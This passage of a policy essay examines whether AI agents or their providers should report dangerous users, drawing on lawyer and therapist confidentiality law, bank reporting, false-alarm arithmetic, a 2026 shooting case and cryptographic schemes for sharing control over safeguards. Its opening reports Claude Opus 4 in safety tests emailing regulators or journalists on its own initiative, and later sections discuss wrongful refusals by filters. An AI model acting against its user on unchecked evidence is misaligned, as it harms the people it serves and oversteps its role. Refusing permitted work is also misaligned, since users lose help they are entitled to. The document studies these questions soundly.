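An agent could also report its user on its own initiative. In safety tests in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed regulators or journalists when it found evidence of fraud and had been told to act boldly. Such reporting is dangerous because an agent usually can't check what it has found. Someone with a grudge could plant a fake plot in an enemy's files so that the enemy's agent would call the police.

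American lawyers must refuse to help a client commit a crime, and must withdraw if continuing to represent the client would mean breaking the law themselves. These duties do not determine whether they may tell anyone.

### When legal privilege ends

Attorney-client privilege lets clients keep their confidential requests for legal advice out of court, so that they can speak frankly to a lawyer, even about crimes they have committed. The crime-fraud exception removes this protection when a client seeks advice in order to commit a future crime or fraud.

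The US Supreme Court explained the exception in *Clark v. United States* (1933), a case about a juror. Genevieve Clark concealed that she had once worked for the defendants' company, got onto the jury in their fraud trial, and cast the only vote for acquittal. At her own trial for contempt of court, she argued that the jury's discussions were secret. The Court compared her to a client who consults a lawyer in order to commit fraud, and wrote that "the privilege takes flight if the relation is abused".

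To end the privilege, an accuser needs prima facie evidence, meaning enough to give the charge some foundation in fact. The privilege can end even if the lawyer is entirely innocent, because the client's purpose is what counts. The same would apply to an agent that a user had tricked into helping.

In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the Court considered what evidence a judge may use. The tax authorities were investigating L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of the Church of Scientology, and wanted two tapes that the Church said contained privileged conversations with lawyers. An appeals court had ruled that the government must prove its case without using the tapes. The Supreme Court disagreed, since some abuses leave no other evidence, and set out a procedure:

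1. Whoever wants the material must give the judge a factual basis for a reasonable, good-faith belief that it may contain evidence of a planned crime or fraud. Any relevant evidence will do if the party obtained it lawfully and no court has ruled it privileged.
2. The judge decides whether to examine the material in private, considering how much of it there is, how important it is and how likely it is to settle the question.
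3. The judge then decides whether the exception applies. If it doesn't, the material stays secret.

The Court kept the first requirement fairly easy to meet because a judge's private review is less intrusive than publication. But it ruled out "groundless fishing expeditions". It didn't settle how much proof the last step requires, and lower courts have since disagreed.

Neither decision requires a lawyer to call the police. The decisions govern what investigators can use once they suspect someone, so they offer little help in finding an unknown attacker. They would suit an investigation that began with other evidence. For example, if a DNA supplier reported a suspicious order, a judge could examine the buyer's conversations with an agent without anybody reading other customers' conversations.

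### What lawyers may reveal

Lawyers also have a broader duty of confidentiality, which covers what they say outside court. The American Bar Association's model *Rule 1.6*, which states adapt for their own use, generally forbids lawyers from revealing information about a client's case without the client's consent. Under one exception, in Rule 1.6(b), a lawyer "may" reveal what is reasonably necessary "to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm".

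The harm needn't be a crime or happen immediately, but a vague suspicion about a client isn't enough to justify reporting. The Oregon State Bar quotes the association's example of a client who has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water. The lawyer may tell the authorities if there is a present and substantial risk that someone who drinks the water will develop a life-threatening disease.

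Illinois made the exception compulsory by replacing "may" with "shall", according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion*. An AI company that is merely allowed to report can wait until it is fairly sure, but a duty to report would make staying silent the riskier choice in doubtful cases.

### The killing of Tatiana Tarasoff

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to a mental hospital. The officers detained him, thought he seemed rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered no further action. Nobody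 told Tarasoff or her parents, and in October Poddar killed her.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California ruled that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger to another person must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, this could mean steps such as warning the potential victim or telling the police. The court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". It also told therapists not to reveal threats routinely, since patients carry out few of them, and to protect the patient's privacy as far as possible when disclosure is necessary.

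The therapists had already reported Poddar, and it hadn't helped. Whether a report helps depends on what the recipient does with it, whereas a warning might have let Tarasoff protect herself.

Psychiatric associations told the court that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The majority accepted that prediction was difficult but thought saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings. One judge, Stanley Mosk, would have limited the duty to therapists who had actually predicted violence. Another, William Clark, rejected the duty altogether. He argued that it would increase violence overall, because without confidentiality some patients would avoid treatment, others would hide their violent thoughts, and those who did speak would stop trusting the therapist.

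California has since refined the rule so that therapists have a duty only to protect the victim, as *No duty to warn in California* explains. They can warn the victim or choose another reasonable way to keep them safe. *Your Duty to Report Serious Threats of Violence*, from the California therapists' association CAMFT, says that therapists also have a separate duty to report serious threats to the police. Such a report bars the patient from having guns for five years, which gives the police a specific ban to enforce.

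*Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* found 70 appeals in lawsuits of this kind between 1985 and 2006, of which victims or families had won only six. Laws that required a warning seemed to protect therapists best, and laws that only permitted one may have left them more exposed. Professionals may therefore prefer a strict duty even if it leads to more unnecessary warnings.

### Did duty-to-warn laws increase homicide?

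In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards tested Clark's prediction. States adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times and in different forms, so he could compare how homicide rates changed in states with and without them. He used a fixed-effects model, which removes lasting differences between states, such as a long history of violence. He found that mandatory laws increased homicides by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5 percent. In a state of 10 million people, that would be 40 more killings a year. He attributes the increase to some patients forgoing treatment that would have prevented violence.

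The estimate is less certain than it looks. It is hard to decide which states have a mandatory duty, because in some the duty comes from court rulings and not from a statute. Edwards counted 33 such states, but a 2002 review by Herbert and colleagues counted 27. The result also changed during the research. An early draft put the increase at 9 percent, according to Behar's 2010 blog post, *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*.

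The effect is also surprisingly large. If people who might discuss violent thoughts with a therapist commit a tenth of all homicides, their killings would have to rise by 50 percent for the total to rise by 5 percent. Many states adopted their laws in the 1980s and early 1990s, when crack cocaine was changing homicide rates at different speeds in different places, and a fixed-effects model doesn't automatically correct for those differences.

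Edwards's study is therefore weak evidence for the 5 percent figure, but a good reason to take the mechanism seriously. An agent that might report its user could also lose the chance to talk that user out of violence. People with no violent plans might stop asking it about depression, drugs or an abusive partner. Refusal discourages these conversations much less, because the user risks only not getting an answer.

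### Millions of bank reports

Banks have a much broader reporting duty. In the United States they must generally file a suspicious activity report on transactions of $5,000 or more that they suspect involve crime, and they must not tell the customer. A bank in doubt is usually safer reporting the customer, because the government can fine it for failing to report, while the law protects it from lawsuits over the reports it files.

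American financial companies filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, published a survey of 19 banks that had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports the previous year. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4 percent of the reports.

The 4 percent figure probably understates how useful the reports are, because banks would like to file fewer of them and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. The tax authority's criminal investigators say that more than 80 percent of the cases they recommend for prosecution involve someone who appears in bank filings. That figure overstates the filings' usefulness, because they include routine reports of large cash transactions and may have played no part in the case.

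Much of the value of bank reports comes from putting them in one database, where investigators can search for a name years later. The same ability to search would make a database of people's requests to their agents dangerous, because those requests would reveal far more than a list of payments.

### A million false alarms

Suppose a billion people use agents and 1,000 of them are dangerous. A detector that identifies 90 percent of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others will flag 900 dangerous people and about a million innocent ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 will be correct.

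Reducing false alarms helps, but the detector has to become extraordinarily accurate before most of its flags are right:

| Innocent users wrongly flagged | Innocent people flagged | Dangerous people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 900 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 900 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 900 | 8% |
| 0.0001% | 1,000 | 900 | 47% |

These error rates are per person. If the detector instead had a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each conversation, and everyone had 100 conversations a year, it would flag about 95 million innocent people, assuming the errors were independent.

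A provider could afford to check a million flags, which would take about 100 full-time reviewers a year at ten minutes each. Even if the police spent a working day on every flag, it would occupy roughly 4,500 officers worldwide. The more serious problem is the harm to the million people whose conversations strangers would read and whom the police would then investigate.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many attacks it would prevent. In the earlier illustration, 1,000 people with murderous intent produced one successful attack a year if nothing stopped them. Reporting 90 percent of them could prevent at most 0.9 attacks a year. If each attack would kill 100,000 people, many people would accept a million mistaken investigations to prevent it. But if refusals, DNA screening and other barriers already stopped 95 percent of attacks, reporting would prevent only about one attack every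 22 years and lead to about 22 million mistaken investigations in that time. Both estimates assume that the police would stop every would-be attacker reported to them, but they failed to stop Poddar.

The same detector could still be good enough for refusals. A million people a year would each be refused an answer, which is annoying but tolerable, and nobody would get a police file. A sensible provider would refuse on fairly weak evidence and require much stronger evidence before reporting anyone.

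### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a local school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the account had been detected by systems that scan for misuse, including use that might further violence.

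OpenAI considered telling the Canadian police but decided against it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) explains that the company referred users to the police only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it hadn't identified credible or imminent planning. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

The ban hadn't worked either, because the shooter had a second account. OpenAI discovered that account only when the police announced her name, according to CP24 (2026). In a letter to Canada's AI minister, the company listed changes it was making and said it would have told the police about her if they had been in place. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized to the town. The premier of British Columbia called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports.

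ChatGPT may also have failed to refuse. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) describes a magazine article alleging, without identifying its sources, that ChatGPT discussed violent scenarios with the shooter despite its safeguards.

With hindsight, OpenAI should have reported her, but it is much harder to say what its general rule for reporting users should have been. Outsiders would need to know how many similar accounts it had banned and how many of those users ever hurt anybody. The police already knew the family and had once taken guns from the home and later returned them, so a report might not have prevented the attack, but it would have given them another reason to investigate.

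The attack was also far smaller than the catastrophes this debate is mainly about. Threats of ordinary violence are much more common than plans for a pandemic, so a system that reports both will mostly report ordinary violence. But public pressure to report is strongest after a shooting, and a system built in response could later report plans for a pandemic too.

### New laws and older duties

CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, argues that the shooting exposed Parliament's failure to set out what AI companies must do when their systems detect dangerous behaviour. That leaves each company to write its own rule and defend it after a disaster.

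In June the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Act and a commission. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that the bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act "responsibly" and require crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. A crisis protocol could range from showing a helpline number to calling the police. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of a Canadian AI safety group, said the bill's effectiveness would depend on such details. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

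American states have concentrated on other dangers. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares laws on chatbots that keep up a relationship with a user. The common themes are telling people they are talking to an AI, protecting children, responding to crises, and preventing chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, and they don't include reporting dangerous users to the police.

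In the United States, online companies that learn of child sexual abuse images on their services must report them to a national centre, though the law doesn't require companies to search for them. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the pictures. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. Conversations are much harder to classify than images, because someone planning a murder and someone writing a novel might use the same words.

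### Calls for an AI privilege

Some people want the law to make conversations with AI more private. In July 2025 Altman said that people should have the same protection when they confide in an AI as when they talk to a therapist or lawyer. OpenAI had a commercial interest in this, because The New York Times was suing it for copyright infringement and a court had ordered it to preserve users' chats. But in September 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI would still scan for serious misuse, and that threats to someone's life or plans to harm others might go to human reviewers.

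Existing legal privilege doesn't seem to cover people who use AI by themselves. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that documents a criminal defendant had produced with Claude while preparing his defence weren't privileged, partly because Claude is not a lawyer.

The best argument for a new legal privilege covering conversations with agents is equality. A rich defendant can discuss a case with a human lawyer in secret, while someone who can afford only an agent may create evidence for the prosecution by doing the same. If agents are supposed to reduce the advantages of wealth, the government shouldn't be able to read the conversations a poorer defendant uses to prepare a case.

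A privilege would keep conversations out of court, but it wouldn't stop the provider from reading them, using them in training or choosing to tell the police. Users would also need something like a lawyer's duty of confidentiality, enforceable against the provider. Both protections could have narrow exceptions for planned crimes and threats to life. This would be better than a blanket privilege, which could hide evidence of a planned massacre, and better than the present arrangement, in which a company can largely set its own terms.

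### Where the comparison with professionals fails

A lawyer or therapist has perhaps a few dozen clients at a time and knows them personally. If one therapist is too quick to call the police, a few patients suffer, but a company that builds the same mistake into its detector repeats it for every user. Scale does let a company measure its errors and correct them everywhere at once, but the company needs a reason to look for them.

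Professionals have personal reasons to be careful. A lawyer can lose their licence for betraying a client without justification or go to prison for helping with a fraud, but an AI agent faces neither penalty. Victims can try to sue the company that provides the agent, but large damages for missed attacks would push the company towards reporting every user it had doubts about, as banks do. A law that punished companies only for failing to report would make this worse. Companies should also face some penalty for careless reports, and wrongly reported users should have a way to clear their names.

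The judge's role is the hardest to reproduce. In *Zolin*, investigators had to show a reason for suspicion before a judge would listen to the tapes, and the Church's lawyers could argue against the investigators. An AI provider can scan everyone's conversations without prior suspicion, decide alone what the results mean, and send them to the police before the user knows anyone has looked. Cryptography might make it impossible to open a conversation without a warrant, but someone would still have to speak for a user who doesn't know about the case.

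## Splitting and auditing control over safeguards

A company that runs a hosted agent can set the rule for what the agent refuses, enforce it, read the conversations it flags, exempt favoured customers and reject everyone else's complaints. Premise 5, that whoever restricts agents gains power over everyone else, would be much weaker if several bodies had to share this control and outsiders could check how they used it. Cryptographers have designed systems that provide some of this sharing or checking for DNA orders, photographs and secret court orders.

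### Five powers

Control over a safeguard consists of five powers, which don't have to belong to the same body:

| Power | How its holder could abuse it | Who holds it for Claude Fable |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the prohibited category | Adding politics or a rival's business to a weapons rule | Anthropic |
| Running the filter | Secretly applying a different rule | Anthropic |
| Seeing flagged cases | Spying on users | Anthropic |
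| Granting exceptions | Favouring allies or paying customers | Anthropic, with the US government for the most sensitive security work |
| Hearing appeals | Burying its own mistakes | Anthropic |

Criminal law already separates most of these roles. Legislators define crimes, police look for them, and judges hear the accused. With an agent, the provider almost has to run the filter, because the filter needs the provider's computers. Somebody else could more easily define the category or hear appeals.

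### SecureDNA's split key

In late 2022, a Swiss foundation launched SecureDNA, a free system for screening DNA orders. Drug companies don't want outsiders to read their orders, and biologists don't want to publish a list of the most dangerous sequences, so the system has to keep both secret. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) explains how to check orders against the list without revealing either.

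The basic tool is a hash, a calculation that turns any text into a scrambled code. The same text always gives the same code, and nobody can run the calculation backwards. A supplier could therefore hash an order and look for the same codes in a hashed list of hazards. But the pieces of DNA are so short that someone could hash every possible piece and use the results to decode the list. SecureDNA prevents this by adding a secret key to the calculation and splitting the key among several servers:

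1. The supplier's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and hashes each one.
2. It disguises each hash with a random number that only the supplier has.
3. It sends the disguised hashes to the key servers, each of which applies its own share of the key.
4. The supplier's software combines the answers and removes the disguise, which leaves a keyed hash.
5. It sends the keyed hashes to a database that contains only keyed hashes of the listed hazards.
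6. The database returns a verdict, with a signed and dated record of which version of the list it used.

An example with small numbers shows how the disguise works. Suppose the hash is 5, the supplier's random number is 3 and the key is 2. The supplier sends 5³, which is 125. The server squares it and returns 15,625. The supplier takes the cube root and gets 25, which is 5². The supplier hasn't learned the key, and the server's operator hasn't learned the hash. Anyone could work out both from numbers this small, but the real system uses enormous ones and a kind of arithmetic in which nobody knows how to do that.

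The key is split by making it the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis and giving each of five servers a different point on the curve as its share. Three points determine a parabola, so any three servers could compute the key together. Two points give no information about the key, because parabolas through them can cross the axis at any height. In practice, the servers use their shares without ever assembling the key, and they regularly replace the shares, so a thief would have to break into three servers before the next replacement.

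Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on more than 67 million letters of DNA that customers in the United States, Europe and China had ordered. It would have refused 0.41 percent of the genes, all of them closely related to a listed hazard. Some of the customers who ordered those genes presumably had good reasons, so SecureDNA allows exceptions. A laboratory's own biosafety officer, rather than the people who run the search, grants them by issuing a digital certificate for the pathogens the laboratory has permission to study. Each order that uses a certificate triggers an automatic notice to the head of the laboratory, the officer and the institution's lawyers.

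Control over the list is less divided. Scientists can add a new threat without showing it to the operators of the key servers, or even to each other. That protects dangerous information, but the operators then help to add entries they can't see and so can't object to. An outside review, *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025), calls the foundation the "singular root of trust" because it generates the key, issues the top-level certificates and releases the software. The review also found that the servers couldn't reliably verify who was contacting them, a weakness the developers fixed in version 1.1.0.

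The split key protects customers' orders, but it doesn't split the power to decide what counts as a hazard. With DNA, the danger is limited. A corrupt curator could delay a rival's research by adding one of the genes it studies to the hazard list, but couldn't use the list to censor a newspaper.

### Apple's lists from two countries

Apple's abandoned plan to look for child abuse images on iPhones did try to divide control over the list. Apple (2021) described the following steps in its security review:

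1. Child safety organizations hash known abuse images with a perceptual hash, which usually gives the same code even after someone crops or resizes a picture.
2. Apple keeps only the hashes that at least two organizations, under different governments, have supplied.
3. Every iPhone receives the same encrypted list. Apple publishes a short code computed from the list, so that users can check their copy and auditors can confirm how Apple built it.
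4. The phone compares each photo on its way to Apple's iCloud storage and attaches an encrypted result that neither the owner nor Apple can read.
5. Once an account passes a threshold, initially 30 matches, Apple can unlock low-resolution copies of the matching photos and no others.
6. Apple's reviewers look at the copies. If they show abuse, Apple closes the account and reports the user.

The threshold used the same idea as SecureDNA's split key. Each match supplied one share of a decryption key, and too few shares revealed nothing.

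The threshold of 30 matches protected very well against accidents. In Apple's test, three out of 100 million harmless photos matched the list. To be safe, the company assumed a rate of one in a million. At that rate, someone with a million photos would expect one false match, and the chance of 30 would be less than one in 10^32, provided the errors were independent. But a threshold does little if someone deliberately corrupts the list. If a government added well-known pictures of a protest, a protester might easily have 30 of them. Apple relied on the two-country rule and its reviewers to prevent that.

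Apple adopted the two-country rule and announced the threshold only after people criticized its original plan, which used a single American clearinghouse, according to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*. (CSAM is child sexual abuse material.) In *Bugs in our Pockets*, a paper by 14 security experts, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) still argued that the rule would last only as long as Apple was able and willing to enforce it. They asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted the same hashes. Apple had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and had removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Governments could also press Apple to lower the threshold. And outsiders couldn't inspect the images behind the list, because possessing them is generally a crime.

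One of the 14, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest, also co-wrote the SecureDNA paper. The two positions are compatible because DNA screening and phone scanning differ. A DNA supplier has to read an order to fill it, and a DNA screening system can only look for DNA. A phone scanner examines things the owner may never have shown anyone, and it could look for almost any picture if its list were changed.

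Apple dropped the plan in December 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023), and later gave reasons similar to the critics'. Its director of user privacy wrote to a child safety group that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance", as quoted in AppleInsider's *Apple provides detailed reasoning behind abandoning iPhone CSAM detection*. He also thought the scanning would give data thieves new vulnerabilities to exploit.

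A hosted agent falls between these cases. Its provider has to process every request, as a DNA supplier does. But an agent that manages someone's email and files reads at least as much private material as Apple's scanner would have, and a filter on its work could search for any subject.

### Secret court orders that the public can check

American police can get a court order that makes a technology company hand over a customer's data. Courts often keep these orders secret and forbid the company from telling the customer. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts. Some orders stay secret indefinitely because the court forgets about them.

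*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a way for the public to check that everyone follows the procedure without learning who the suspects are. It uses two cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. To make a commitment, a judge publishes a code computed from an order. Nobody can work out the order from the code, and the judge can't later produce a different order that matches it. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the police can prove that the email address in their request is the one in the judge's order without showing the address.

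All the parties post to a public ledger, a record that people can add to but can't edit:

1. The judge posts a commitment to the order and the date on which its secrecy ends.
2. The police post a commitment to their request and a zero-knowledge proof that it matches the order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over and a proof that the order covered all of it.
4. When the secrecy ends, the judge publishes the order, and anyone can check it against the original commitment.

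The courts can also publish national totals without revealing any judge's own figures. A judge who has issued seven orders picks 12 random-looking numbers that add up to seven and sends one to each of 12 appeals courts. Each appeals court adds up the numbers it receives from all the judges, and the 12 sums add up to the national total.

Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under their system, a forged order would have lacked a judge's commitment, so the prosecutor couldn't have produced a valid proof.

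The ledger contains only what people post there, so if the police and a company collude, they can leave a search off it entirely. The public may then never find out unless the data turns up as evidence in court. The proofs also can't show whether a judge was right to approve a search, only that the judge did, which is a serious limit when judges approve nearly every request, as they do with delayed-notice searches. In August 2018 the researchers were still looking into a prototype with federal judges, according to MIT News' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance*.

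### A version for agents

An AI provider could combine parts of all three designs:

1. **A published rule.** The provider says in ordinary language what its agent won't help with.
2. **A logged filter.** It trains a filter to apply the rule and posts a hash of the exact file on a public ledger. Changing a single digit of the file would change the hash.
3. **Signatures.** Independent bodies test the filter, and sign the hash if they think the filter fits the rule.
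4. **Protected hardware.** The filter runs in a sealed part of the processor, as in the private mode described earlier. The chip reports the hash of the software it is running, and the user's device sends nothing unless that hash is on the ledger with enough signatures.
5. **Outside exceptions.** A university or professional body certifies researchers who need blocked material.
6. **Receipts.** When the filter blocks a request, the user gets a signed record of which part of the rule it applied. The user can take this to an independent appeals body and decide whether to show it the conversation.

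This would make it hard to swap the filter secretly. But a provider could retrain the main model to refuse more kinds of requests without changing the filter. When Anthropic first released Fable, it secretly made the model's answers worse for some AI researchers, and a check on the filter alone might have missed that. The signed hash would have to cover the model and its standing instructions too, so the signers would need to approve every update.

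The design also requires trusting the chipmaker, because a dishonest one could vouch for software that isn't running. It covers only hosted agents, not open-weight models that people run themselves.

### Five keys and four signatures

Suppose five bodies hold signing keys: the developer, a government health agency, an academy of sciences, a civil liberties group and a regulator in another country. The published rule covers only biological weapons that could cause mass deaths. Any change to what the rule covers needs four signatures, so any two bodies can block it. Removing a subject needs four signatures, just as adding one does, because otherwise a careless developer could switch off the protection by itself.

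After a week of riots, the government asks the developer to block help with organizing unlawful protests. The developer wants a government contract and signs. The health agency signs too, but the other three bodies refuse. Because the new filter has only two signatures, users' devices reject it and keep running the old one. A month later, testers discover that the filter misses a newly identified pathogen. Four bodies sign a correction within a day, and it takes effect while the fifth is still studying it.

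To see how the number of signatures matters, suppose, purely for illustration, that each body independently has a 10 percent chance of signing an improper extension and a 90 percent chance of approving an urgent and justified one within a day.

| Signatures needed | Improper change passes | Justified change passes within a day |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 10% | 90% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99% |
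| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring four of the five signatures makes an improper change about 200 times less likely than leaving the decision to one body, with no loss of speed. Requiring all five would delay four in ten urgent corrections.

### How the split can fail

These results depend on the five bodies being independent. If a government can pressure three of them into always signing together, the chance of an improper change rises from 0.05 to 1.9 percent. If it can pressure four, the chance returns to 10 percent, the same as without the split. Cryptography can count signatures but can't detect whether anyone signed under pressure. It therefore matters a great deal who appoints the signers, who pays them and which courts they answer to. It also matters who can replace them, because a government with that power doesn't need to persuade the existing signers.

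Splitting control gives the developer a useful answer to a court that orders it to widen its filter, because a developer with one key out of five couldn't do so by itself. BT had no such answer when a court told it to extend Cleanfeed to copyright infringement, because it could make the change alone. A government could still ban agents that need a foreign regulator's signature.

Secrecy is a harder problem. Abelson and colleagues argue that it is incompatible with accountability in systems like Apple's, since even an auditor has to trust that the material behind the list is what its compilers claim. A weapons filter could be somewhat more accountable, because its category can be public even if some of its training examples can't. Inspectors chosen by each of the five bodies could read a random sample of the secret examples, and a biologist could tell if one concerned a political party rather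 than a pathogen. The public would still have to trust the inspectors.

Filters that judge meaning are much harder to verify than filters that look for exact matches. When SecureDNA refuses an order, someone with access to its list of blocked sequences can trace the refusal to a particular sequence. An AI classifier has no such list, and although a hash proves which classifier is running, nobody can work out everything the classifier would block by reading its millions of parameters.

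Even ordinary software can hide traps that experts can't find. Abelson and colleagues retell a story about Robert Morris, a chief scientist at the National Security Agency, who was certain that his experts could find any hidden trap in a program of under 10,000 lines. James Gosler of Sandia National Laboratories gave them a program of under 3,000 lines, and they couldn't find the trap he had hidden in it.

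The signers would therefore have to rely on testing. If they ask 3,000 harmless political questions and the filter blocks none, they can be about 95 percent confident, by the rule of three, that it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of such questions. But someone could train a filter to block questions about one politician, and it would pass unless a tester asked about that politician. Testers should choose their own questions and keep them secret until the test. Users' receipts could reveal some of what the tests missed.

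Urgent changes need a faster procedure, which people could abuse. One option is to let two bodies strengthen the filter for seven days, after which the change lapses unless four approve it. This power should cover only the weapons already in the published rule, so that nobody can use an emergency to add a new subject. The two bodies also should not be able to renew the same change, or they could keep it going for years.

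### Auditors and boards

The arrangements that companies and governments have actually made divide control far less. Under the White House Accord, the six signatory companies have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, with no stated deadline for finishing the audit. They also have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, and aim by then to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

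As Mascellino describes the Accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls on dangerous capabilities work and reports to the board committee. This checks for filters that block too little, but it gives people outside the company no say in what the filters cover and no one to complain to when they block too much.

The deadlines are also in an odd order, since the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they would presumably audit against. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticized a proposed federal AI framework because its requirements, including third-party audits, depended on earlier steps that the framework didn't spell out.

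Axios reports that Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases meet them. This gives the board some power over which models Meta may release, but not obviously over what an agent may refuse to do for its user. Meta has experience with independent appeals, though. In 2020 its Oversight Board began hearing cases about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and the company promised to follow its decisions on individual posts.

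The European Commission is more independent of the companies than an auditor they hire, and it can fine them. But it is a single body, and its powers over general-purpose models exist mainly to deal with dangerous ones. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms such as social networks, offers a better precedent for appeals. A platform that removes a post must give its reasons, and the user can take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision isn't binding. The AI Act has no comparable procedure for someone whose agent refuses a request.

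The most obvious gap is in audits of wrongful refusals. The main figures on how often Fable's filters interrupt people and how far the biology blocks later fell come from Anthropic. Outsiders can test refusals with their own questions. XSTest, which academic researchers published in 2023, contains 250 harmless prompts that can sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process on a computer. But invented questions can't show how often a filter blocks real doctors or programmers.

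To estimate what share of blocked requests are harmless, independent reviewers would need a random sample of requests the filter had blocked. A sample of 1,000 would be enough. If 850 turned out to be harmless, the true share would almost certainly be between 82 and 88 percent. The provider could ask the users who made the requests for permission before anyone read their conversations, but people with something to hide would be more likely to refuse, so the sample would overstate the harmless share and make the filter look worse than it is.
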